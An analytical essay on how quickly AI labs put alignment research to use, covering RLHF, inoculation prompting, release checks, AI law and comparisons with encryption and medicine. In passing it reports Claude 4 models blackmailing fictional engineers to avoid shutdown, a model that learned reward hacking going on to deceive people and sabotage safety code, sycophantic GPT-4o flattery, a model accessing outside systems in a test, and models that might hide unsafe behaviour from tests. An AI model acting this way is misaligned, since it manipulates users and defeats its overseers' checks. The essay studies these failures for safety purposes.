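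A firm that adopts a technology early may still be slow to use it everywhere. Levin, Levin and Meisel (1992), in *Market Structure, Uncertainty, and Intrafirm Diffusion*, followed 63 grocery chains in 32 large American cities month by month. Chains with larger market shares got their first scanners sooner but then spread them through their stores more slowly. If frontier labs behave the same way, judging a large lab by when it first used a technique will overstate how widely it uses that technique.

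None of these studies compares five adopters with 5,000, and all of them concern equipment that was profitable for the firm that bought it. RLHF may have been profitable for the labs, as cash machines were for banks. Labs have little reason to race to adopt a technique that only makes a model safer, so they are more likely to all wait and adopt it late.

### Browsers and servers

The web is a more direct comparison because a few companies control one end of most connections and many people control the other. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects web traffic, including traffic that attackers record today. *Post-quantum encryption* is designed to withstand this, but it protects a connection only if both the browser and the server support the new method for agreeing on a secret key.

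Cloudflare is a company that relays traffic between visitors and its customers' websites, so it can observe both ends. A visitor's browser connects to Cloudflare, and when Cloudflare needs something it has not stored, it opens a second connection to the customer's own machine, called the origin server. The dated shares below come from Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) and *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026), and from Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit's *Automatic Key Exchange*.

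| Date | Visitors' side | Origin servers that support the method |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 0.5% |
| Start of 2024 | under 3% | |
| Start of 2025 | | under 1% |
| October 2025 | over 50% of human traffic | 3.7% |
| February 2026 | over 60% | about 10% |
| September 2026 | | 12.8% |

In about two years, adoption of the method rose by nearly 60 percentage points among visitors but by fewer than ten among origin servers. Google's Chrome browser switched the method on by default for desktop computers in March 2024. Chrome on Android phones and Firefox on desktops followed that November, and Apple began to do the same across its devices in October 2025. Users only had to accept an update. Cloudflare attributes the slower growth among servers to the much larger number of people who have to act.

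Even so, much of the progress on servers came from a few decisions. Support barely changed through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, the year OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, turned on post-quantum encryption by default. After that, operators could get it through a routine update without deciding to adopt it.

Public websites show this more strongly. Westerbaan (2026), in *Let's stay encrypted*, reported that 41% of popular sites supported the new method in February 2026, up from 28% in March 2025. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, tested 819,002 sites and found that about 44% used it. He credits Cloudflare and Google, which turned it on by default and act as intermediaries for an enormous number of sites. Two companies in effect made the change for hundreds of thousands of websites. Support is much lower among origin servers, which have no intermediary to make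 the change for them.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of adopters. The visitor figure is based on traffic, so one popular browser counts heavily, while the server figure counts an almost idle machine as much as a busy one. Counting domains instead of servers gives a higher figure. Ahmad and colleagues found that about 33% of the first million or so domains Cloudflare scanned for a new automatic system could be set to prefer the post-quantum method. Browsers also tend to update themselves, whereas many servers aren't updated until an administrator does it. Some of the gap would probably remain even with only five server operators, if all five were careless about updates.

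Automated programs, or bots, also visit websites, and many different people write them. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) puts the post-quantum share of all requests to Cloudflare, including those from bots, at 57.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier. That is still below the 60% Cloudflare reported for the visitors' side in February. Westerbaan expects support to take many years to pass 95%, much as the independent model would predict for a large population.

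A single adopter can have many decisions to make, as Cloudflare's upgrade of its own network shows. In 2023 the company asked every engineering team to stop its work, list the connections its products relied on, and upgrade them. Most upgrades were simple, and many teams already had the new method through ordinary software updates, but the effort was by far the largest of the company's post-quantum projects. Two years later some internal connections still had not been upgraded, and one of the most important, between Cloudflare and an app its users install, was upgraded only in September 2025.

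The browser makers were also fast only in the last stage. Chrome ran its first post-quantum experiment in July 2016, nearly eight years before it made the method a default, and the other major browsers then took only 19 months to follow. Part of the earlier delay came from choosing and testing the mathematics, and part came from faulty network equipment. The longer post-quantum keys made a browser's opening message too big for a single packet of data, which caused some equipment to fail. Google had to track down the vendors and persuade them to fix their products. Cloudflare estimates that Chrome would probably have begun its rollout five years earlier without these faults.

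## What labs have in place of regulatory trials

Labs have no regulator to satisfy, so each one runs its own checks on a new model, and its managers decide whether the results are good enough. This takes far less time than the roughly six years of clinical testing for a new drug, but it gives much weaker evidence that any particular technique works.

### The checks before a release

The fullest public account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. OpenAI often prepares an update by testing many small changes to post-training separately and then combining them in one model. As of May 2025, that model went through four kinds of check:

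- In offline evaluations, staff ran the model on sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- Experienced staff spent a lot of time talking to the model, looking for faults that automated tests miss.
- Safety evaluations tested mainly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and a bad result could block the launch. For the most advanced models, they included tests for severe risks such as help with bioweapons, and attacks by internal and external red teams.
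- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination, where a model makes up facts, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

The A/B test is the closest of the four to a clinical trial, and a company with many users can run one quickly. But it measures whether people like the model, so a technique that reduces flattery may do badly if people enjoy being flattered. The flattering GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test.

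In a drug trial, the two groups of patients ideally differ only in the drug, so a difference in their health shows what the drug does. Launch checks, by contrast, test a finished model that combines many changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the flattery. A model can also pass every check while one of the techniques in it does nothing.

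After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

OpenAI's main 2026 account, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers only severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise about everyday behaviour. Under the framework, OpenAI tests a model before deployment and compares the results with levels set in advance, then weighs other evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts, to reach an overall judgment. If too much risk remains, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. Otherwise it writes down why the risk is acceptable, drawing on advice from an internal Safety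 Advisory Group.

This is a real approval gate, but OpenAI sets the thresholds and makes the decision. The part most relevant to alignment is a set of three tiers for the risk that people lose control of a model. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection by many kinds of test. OpenAI still calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI systems that improve themselves.

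Other companies have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that companies typically plan evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. Checks during training matter because a model can do harm before release. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

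### What the law requires

As of late November 2026, none of the main laws on frontier AI requires developers to get approval for a training technique. Three American states have passed frontier AI laws, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The details in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

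| State law | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and reports on models, report critical incidents within 72 hours; penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
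| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws give a lab's own checks some legal force because, as AEI notes, mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. But the Illinois audits concern compliance, so an auditor may confirm that a lab ran the tests it promised without finding out whether the tests were any good.

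The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice sets out how they can do so. OpenAI uses its governance framework as its public summary under the code and as its framework under California's law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if post-training changes the model's capabilities. A lab that uses a new technique may therefore have to update its reports in Europe, but it doesn't need a licence to use the technique.

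The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

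The government has already delayed models. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 came only ten days after the order, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the government had cleared a broad launch, 12 days after the limited one. The rules behind these decisions are hard to assess because the administration had still not published its framework in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it is unclear even which models the framework covers.

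The government created this informal gate out of concern about the models' hacking abilities. A lab could change its post-training without triggering a review, unless the government wanted to see the model anyway.

Stricter rules may follow. Tam describes bills in Congress that would require evaluations before deployment, though none has become law. Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of extreme harm, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That bill would restrict dangerous models, but a lab could still adopt an ineffective alignment technique without breaking any rule.

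### What is lost without a trial

Medicine has had untested practices too. For 25 years, doctors widely gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, without evidence that it was effective. Lidocaine was already an established drug, so doctors could use it this way without waiting for a regulator to license a new one. The idea was plausible because lidocaine can calm an irregular heartbeat. But when a patient survived, the doctor could not tell whether the patient would have survived without the drug. A lab has the same difficulty if it adds a technique to a model that then behaves well.

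Independent researchers could supply some of the missing evidence by repeating one another's work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Four of the papers were about RLHF, three about red teaming and safety evaluation, two about the internal workings of models, and one about robustness.

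With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 27.8%, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could have independent verification even though none in this sample did. One person did all the coding, and a study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way. The measure is also strict, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. It would be fairer to check, a few years after publication, whether anyone had tried to repeat the result.

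In the pilot, all four papers on red teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none of the six on RLHF and the internal workings of models did. If that pattern holds in the larger study, researchers seldom publish worst-case tests together with the methods that most need them.

Peer review is a weaker check than replication, since reviewers usually read a paper without repeating the work, but some alignment research hasn't even been peer reviewed. One example is research on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation engineers have relied on them for decades, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists 13 documents on safety cases for frontier AI and reports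 that none had undergone formal peer review. The list is only illustrative, and two of the documents are company policies, which wouldn't be expected to go to a journal.

Feakins and colleagues give an example of a mistake that reviewers might have caught. One influential paper suggested examining a "risk case" alongside each safety case, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cited the suggestion. But safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, had already considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors had meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. The critics come from traditional safety engineering and may be too attached to its methods, but a reviewer from that field would at least have raised the objection before the idea spread.

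They also object that AI developers tend to call a system safe because tests found no problems. Aircraft engineers test their planes too, but they rely mainly on decisions made throughout the design process to reduce the chance of a crash. This criticism is especially serious for alignment because, as Navaie notes, an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test.

### Does skipping the gate save years?

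The argument for having no gate is that improvements reach users sooner. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that rate, about seven updates would come out during a review lasting a year and a half, as for a new drug. Kristian Stout, ICLE's director of innovation policy, warns in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the voluntary federal review could become a gate that slows innovation and favours established companies.

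But an AI review doesn't have to take as long as a drug review. The federal window is at most 30 days, and the wait for GPT-5.6 was 12 days. As with drugs, collecting the evidence could take much longer than reviewing it, depending on what the evidence has to show. A lab can find out within days whether a new model flatters people, but finding out whether a technique stops a very capable model from deceiving its developers might take years, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do it. Skipping a trial saves the most time when the trial would be hardest to run, which is also when the lab knows least about whether the technique works.

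Requiring regulatory approval could even speed up the adoption of alignment research. If a regulator refused to clear models without good evidence of alignment, labs would gain a commercial reason to adopt techniques whose only benefit is safety. No government has tried this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The case against skipping regulatory trials is that users become the test subjects, and errors spread as fast as improvements. Medicine's slow adoption of treatments gives patients some accidental protection. If use of a harmful treatment grew by 3.2 percentage points a year, the average that Balas and Boren calculated, and doctors discovered the harm after one year, only about 3% of eligible patients would have received it. By contrast, OpenAI took two days to roll out the update that made its model flatter users.

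Outside scrutiny could catch some errors earlier, but there is little of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI systems get less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts do. Even when a developer gives outsiders access to confidential information, the developer can strongly influence what they examine and publish. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to have much deeper access, but they don't think a single inspection before release would be enough, because AI systems change so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend continuous monitoring, with further reviews after major changes or serious incidents. This would provide less certainty than a trial, but the evidence would stay current.

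### When a rollback can replace a trial

Defenders of speed can reply that a lab can withdraw a bad model much faster than doctors abandon a bad treatment. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering update within five days. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If every mistake were this easy to notice and reverse, a lab could reasonably release a technique with little evidence and see what happened.

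This works only if someone notices the problem. Flattery is easy to see in a conversation, and many users saw it at once. A slight bias in medical advice might go unnoticed for months. Developers would see nothing wrong with a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test, so it could stay in use even longer, much as lidocaine did.

Some harm also remains after a rollback. OpenAI acknowledged that the GPT-4o update could validate users' doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and restoring the old model doesn't undo what a user has already done. Restoring an old model also can't undo an intrusion into someone else's computer system. If the lab has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model at all, because other people have copies.

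Rollback helps least when the faulty technique is a test or a monitor. Suppose a lab relies on a deception detector for a year and then learns that the detector never worked. The lab can switch it off in a day, but must also re-examine every model whose release depended on the detector's results. The older models it might go back to may have passed the same faulty test.

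## How fast labs have put their own alignment research to use

Since the end of 2022, frontier labs have put several alignment techniques into their products within about four months of publishing them, and sometimes before. RLHF, the best-known technique, took between three and a half and five and a half years, depending on which OpenAI product counts as its first use, but for most of that time OpenAI had no language product to use it in. These examples include only techniques that labs adopted. Labs appear not to have adopted several well-known proposals from 2018 and earlier, and counting those raises the typical lag from months to years.

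### Why it helps to employ the researcher

Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. The paper argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, much as students learn the programming language LISP more easily if they have already learned Pascal. Firms that do their own research are therefore better at using other people's.

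A lab's own findings also have to reach the people who train its products, who may not be the people who did the research. Cohen and Levinthal point out that units of a firm need a shared vocabulary and some shared expertise to pass knowledge to each other. An alignment researcher and a post-training engineer at the same lab are likely to have both.

Some of what the labs know never gets written down. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained with human feedback. OpenAI's researchers used written instructions, comments on particular examples and informal conversations to guide the people who rated the answers. Another lab could copy the instructions if OpenAI published them, but it would have to work out for itself whatever the raters had learned in conversation.

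Employees can also experiment on the real model. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They knew that most of the models' safety training had been ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using software tools, and they could retrain Claude Sonnet 4 from its unfinished base version to see what helped. An outsider could have reproduced the blackmail by sending Claude the same prompts, but could not have checked or changed the training data.

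Researchers and product engineers at the same company report to the same executives, who can settle disputes and move staff. At OpenAI, some members of the team that developed RLHF for language models began applying it to products themselves. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which grew into a separate team, and he and Jan Leike wrote the announcement of InstructGPT. The researchers and product engineers could share code without first negotiating a contract.

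Researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs. Leike co-wrote the first RLHF paper at DeepMind in 2017, the InstructGPT paper at OpenAI, and *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic.

In-house research has a drawback too. Cohen and Levinthal warned that people who share a very specialised language may communicate well with one another but fail to take in outside ideas, which can lead to "not invented here" syndrome. They also argued that a firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to build expertise in it later. A lab with few alignment researchers might therefore struggle to use even techniques that its competitors have described in full.

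### Dated cases

Each lag below is the time from a technique's first publication to its first documented use in a lab's products or in training those products. A negative lag means the technique was used before it was published. An API is the interface through which outside developers use a lab's models.

| Technique | First published | Documented use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | January 2021, early InstructGPT in OpenAI's API | 3 years 7 months |
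| | | January 2022, default models in the API | 4 years 7 months |
| | | November 2022, ChatGPT | 5 years 5 months |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023, Claude | 3 months |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024, o1 | about −2 weeks |
| Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content | January 2025 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 4 months |
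| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | By November 2025, training of Claude models | about 1 month or less |
| Training on advice about ethical dilemmas | May 2026 | Probably November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | about −5 months |
| Neologism inoculation prompting | November 2026 | None known | Not yet known |

*Constitutional AI* is Anthropic's method for replacing some human ratings with ratings by an AI model. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and learns from the rewritten versions. A model then uses the same principles to choose the better of two answers, and training continues much as in RLHF. Anthropic released Claude three months after the paper, but partner companies had already been testing Claude for some months, so the true lag between publication and use may be close to zero.

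OpenAI published a paper on *deliberative alignment* on 20 December 2024. The technique teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The paper reported results for o1, which OpenAI had released in full on 5 December. A preview of o1 had been available since September, so if OpenAI trained the preview in the same way, it was using the technique three months before it published the paper.

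*Inoculation prompting* is meant to stop a model from learning bad habits from flawed training data. One common habit is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes a particular test but does not work in general. With inoculation prompting, developers tell the model to cheat during training, rather than forbidding it, and then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

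Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inoculation Prompting* that this works because a model that already cheats on request has little left to learn from examples of cheating. For example, if a model starts out cheating on 5% of its tasks and training rewards it for cheating on 80%, ordinary training would add 75 percentage points of cheating, which would remain afterwards. If an instruction to cheat already raises the rate to 75%, training would add only five points, and most of the cheating should disappear when the instruction is removed. The full version of *Inoculation Prompting* sketches this argument mathematically. It also notes that developers can easily compare many instructions, because they can measure how strongly each one brings out the behaviour before training.

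Wichers and colleagues tested the technique in four settings, all using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Most of the team were on training programmes for alignment researchers, and two worked at Anthropic. The following month, Anthropic published a test much closer to its own work. Its researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people and sabotage code for the safety study. Strict warnings against cheating made this wider misbehaviour worse, while permission to cheat greatly reduced it. Anthropic said it already used the technique in training Claude, as a backstop in case some cheating went undetected.

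Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting before researchers had learned much about its limits. Tan and colleagues (2025), who studied the technique at the same time and named it, had found that a prompt such as "You are evil" could bring the unwanted behaviour back. Wong and colleagues later found that the technique only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning (reported in Africa and Holmes, 2026, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*). By then Anthropic had used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. A backup measure can be useful even if it often fails, provided nobody relies on it alone.

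Africa, of the organisation Resolution, and Holmes, of the UK AI Security Institute, propose a version of inoculation that users can't undo by typing. They replace the English instruction with an invented word and remove that word from the model's vocabulary before release. In one test on extreme-sports advice, typing the English instruction made 32% of answers misaligned when the model had been trained with an earlier form of inoculation, but only 0.1% with the new one. The method also worked on reward hacking, but it failed on flattery and harassment, and it made one of three models lose some of the good behaviour that the training was meant to teach. All three were open-weight models of around 30 billion parameters. A frontier lab would have to repeat the tests on its own models, a step it could have skipped if its own researchers had done the work.

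The other 2026 case began with the Claude 4 blackmail. Anthropic first tried to fix this by training models on invented scenarios that closely resembled the test. In one experiment, about 10,000 examples of Claude refusing to misbehave reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which Claude also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues then tried training examples less similar to the test, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These worked as well as the test-like scenarios with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

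Claude 4 came out in May 2025. The first remedy reached users four months later, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and the more general methods seem to have arrived with Opus 4.5 in November. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so the first remedy mostly fixed the test result. Dating adoption from Sonnet 4.5 gives a short lag, but for a remedy that Anthropic's own researchers now consider poor.

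Labs could adopt the techniques published since 2022 more easily than RLHF because they already had systems for post-training. Constitutional AI replaces the source of some ratings, and inoculation prompting changes only the text that accompanies the training tasks. These changes are much easier to make than building a system to collect human ratings and train on them. The short lags may therefore be only partly due to labs employing the researchers. Similarly, industry involvement may only partly explain why medical findings that industry helped to produce are clinically tested faster.

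### What held up RLHF

In the first RLHF paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. The work did not involve language. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one they preferred. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a complex new behaviour.

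Paul Christiano wanted a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models by the first half of 2018. As he recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he and a colleague built a prototype in mid-2017, using a type of network older than the transformers behind today's language models. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team started work in 2018 and had to build much of its own infrastructure while other OpenAI researchers were developing GPT-2.

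In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published the team's results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They needed only 5,000 human comparisons to make a model write in a chosen style. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The raters liked these summaries, but the researchers suspected that the model was exploiting the raters' simple rules of thumb.

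A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) described a more polished version with three repeatable steps. People compare pairs of summaries, a second model learns to predict which summary people will prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the summariser to write summaries that this model scores highly. Christiano thought the method now seemed ready for use in products.

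| Period | Length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to September 2019 | 27 months | Moving from games to language |
| September 2019 to September 2020 | 12 months | Making the method reliable; OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 |
| September 2020 to January 2021 | 4 months | Getting a first version to customers |
| January 2021 to January 2022 | 12 months | Going from a beta version to the default |
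| January 2022 to November 2022 | 10 months | Going from the API to ChatGPT |

OpenAI had no language product that RLHF could improve until its API opened, 36 months after the first paper. Customers could use the early InstructGPT seven months later. Going by these dates, the decision and the engineering took at most four to seven of the 43 months between the first paper and the first use.

Only some of the other 36 months were spent waiting for better language models. The failed prototype suggests that the models of 2017 were too weak, but Christiano also says that his timetable was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5, which is an ordinary research delay. By 2019, size alone was probably not the obstacle. The largest GPT-2, from that year, had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI's raters later preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion to those of the original GPT-3,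 which had 175 billion. However, GPT-2 was weaker than its size suggests, and OpenAI did not yet have customers whose requests it could use to decide what to train for.

Collecting those requests accounts for part of the year between the beta and the default. OpenAI trained the 2022 research models partly on prompts that customers had typed into the January 2021 version, so it needed an early release to gather data for a better one. It also found that training on customers' tasks made the models worse at some academic tests, and it reduced this decline by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. According to Fortune (2022), beta customers much preferred InstructGPT, even though it still did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some of those tests. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default but let customers keep using GPT-3, so the new model still didn't cover all use.

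This account could change considerably depending on which training method counts. OpenAI acknowledged that the models it deployed in January 2022 used a "slightly different training method" from the one in its research. Christiano later described one of the API's 2022 models, text-davinci-002, as the product of supervised training, and its successor, text-davinci-003, as the one trained with RLHF. The successor came out in November 2022, in the same week as ChatGPT. If only the full method counts, including reinforcement learning, the time from a production-ready technique to its use was 26 months (40% of the whole lag), compared with four months (9%) if the January 2021 version counts.

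The difference between four months and 26 months matters more than the total for the comparison with medicine. Having few adopters and employing the researchers could shorten the decision, but neither would have made GPT-3 arrive sooner. OpenAI decided very quickly under the looser definition but took more than two years under the stricter one, although the simpler methods it used in the meantime gave customers much of the benefit. Christiano thought the practical difference between the supervised and RLHF models was modest.

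### How publication dates distort the lags

A lab may wait to publish a technique until it is in a product. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT in a 2022 paper, about a year after customers first used an early version. Counting from that paper gives RLHF a lag of about minus one year, while counting from the 2017 paper gives 3 years and 7 months. Both start dates are valid, but an average across techniques is meaningless if it counts some from an early paper and others from a late one.

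The lag could be measured from even earlier, because work always begins before the paper. Christiano wrote his first post on the idea behind RLHF in 2015, which would add about two years. For the newer techniques, the earlier dates are mostly unknown. Anthropic's November 2025 statement shows that it was already using inoculation prompting by then, but the company may have begun before the October papers appeared. Even when the lag is negative, researchers still needed time to find out that the method worked and get it into training, which they did out of public view.

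The lag from a known problem to a remedy avoids some of this trouble, because holding back a paper doesn't change it. For the Claude 4 blackmail problem, the lag was four to six months from the model's release. But measuring it requires a public date for the problem, and labs don't announce every problem they find.

The end point is just as important. Balas and Boren's 17-year lag ends when half of eligible patients receive a treatment, whereas the lags for alignment techniques end when one lab first uses them. In medicine, a hospital often first uses a treatment during its trial, before the result is published, so many treatments would also have a negative lag if measured to first use. A fair comparison would follow each alignment technique until it covered half of all frontier model use, which is difficult because labs rarely disclose which of their models a technique applies to.

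A lab that announces a technique may use it narrowly, and the technique may contribute little even if the date of first use is correct. Anthropic used inoculation prompting in particular training settings. It credits the improvement in its models to its ethical-advice work and to "more prosaic improvements" to data and rewards.

### Techniques that labs have not adopted

The dated cases are also a biased sample, because almost all of them are successes. Labs tend to write about methods that worked rather than methods that a product team looked at and ignored. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, say they picked techniques they had found surprisingly effective.

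A better sample would start with every technique that researchers proposed in some period and follow each one forward. The medical study of 101 promising claims did this and found only five with a licence for clinical use about 20 years later. No comparable study seems to exist for alignment, but it is easy to name proposals from 2018 or earlier that do not appear in the labs' public accounts of how they train their products:

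| Technique | Proposed | Age in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizers: an AI system picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the one that scores highest | 2016 | 10 years |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: the system treats a person's goal as unknown and learns it from what the person does | 2016 | 10 years |
| Debate: two AI systems argue and a person judges | May 2018 | 8 years |
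| Relative reachability: the system loses reward for side effects that put other outcomes out of reach | June 2018 | 8 years |
| Iterated amplification: a person solves hard problems with help from AI systems, and a new system learns from the results | October 2018 | 8 years |
| Recursive reward modelling: AI systems that people have already trained help them rate the next system's work | November 2018 | 8 years |

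These cases are censored, meaning that the research had not yet been put to use when last observed. Leaving them out makes labs look faster than they are, just as surveying only people who have found a job makes unemployment look shorter than it is.

The six techniques that labs adopted took a median of two months to reach use (43, 4, 3, 1, 0 and 0 months), counting negative lags as zero and using the earliest date for RLHF. Including the six unadopted techniques raises the median to more than three and a half years, because half of the twelve reached use within 43 months and the other half still haven't after at least eight years.

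Labs have not yet adopted six of the twelve techniques, so estimating the average time to adoption requires an assumption about the future. If every technique had the same fixed chance of adoption each month, the best estimate would be the total time that all twelve have been available before adoption, divided by the number of adoptions. The six adopted techniques took 51 months in total, which gives an average of eight and a half months if the others are left out. The other six have gone unadopted for a combined 52 years, and including them raises the estimate to a little over nine years.

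This estimate depends heavily on which proposals are on the list. Adding six more that had gone unused for eight years would raise it to about 17 years, the same as the famous medical figure, and anyone who searched the literature could find six. The estimate also wrongly assumes that every technique has an equal chance of being adopted. The unadopted techniques are older, and researchers designed several for a different kind of AI. Relative reachability, for example, is better suited to a robot that might break a vase than to a chatbot. Labs may never adopt such a technique, however quickly they decide which research to use.

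It isn't always clear whether a technique has gone unused. The main ingredient of recursive reward modelling is AI help with rating, and AI systems now supply some of the ratings in methods such as Constitutional AI. Counting this as adoption would move recursive reward modelling from the unadopted list to the successes, with a lag of about four years if Claude was the first product to use it.

The unadopted techniques may also need more capable models, as RLHF did. A comment under Christiano's post says that most of the follow-up work to RLHF did not work well with GPT-3. The commenter had expected debate and related methods to become interesting with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and concluded that this guess was too low by about two orders of magnitude. If that is the main reason for the delay, few of these techniques have been ready for labs to adopt, and the age of the proposals is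 poor evidence that labs are slow to adopt what works.

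## Research a company has and does not use

Some findings go unused even when they are ready to use and the company's staff know about them. A lab makes one decision about each release, but several groups have to act before a finding can affect that decision. Researchers must know about the finding, post-training staff must change the data or the rewards, testers must look for the problem, and the managers who approve the launch must take the result into account.

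Suppose a technique needs four teams to act, and each takes six months on average. If they start together and work independently, the last finishes after about a year, but if each waits for the one before, the technique takes two years. And if each team has an 80% chance of acting at all, the chance that all four do is 41%.

The best-documented example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a false claim because the user believes it.

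### What researchers knew about sycophancy by 2023

In December 2022, Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In their tests, an invented user stated a view, for example on politics or philosophy, and then asked a multiple-choice question. Models trained with RLHF tended to pick the answer that fitted that view.

It was unclear whether commercial products did the same in ordinary use. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants that October: two versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. They ran four tests:

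- They asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, and varied whether the user claimed to like it or to have written it. The assistants gave more positive feedback when the user liked the text and more negative feedback when the user disliked it.
- After an assistant had answered a question, they expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
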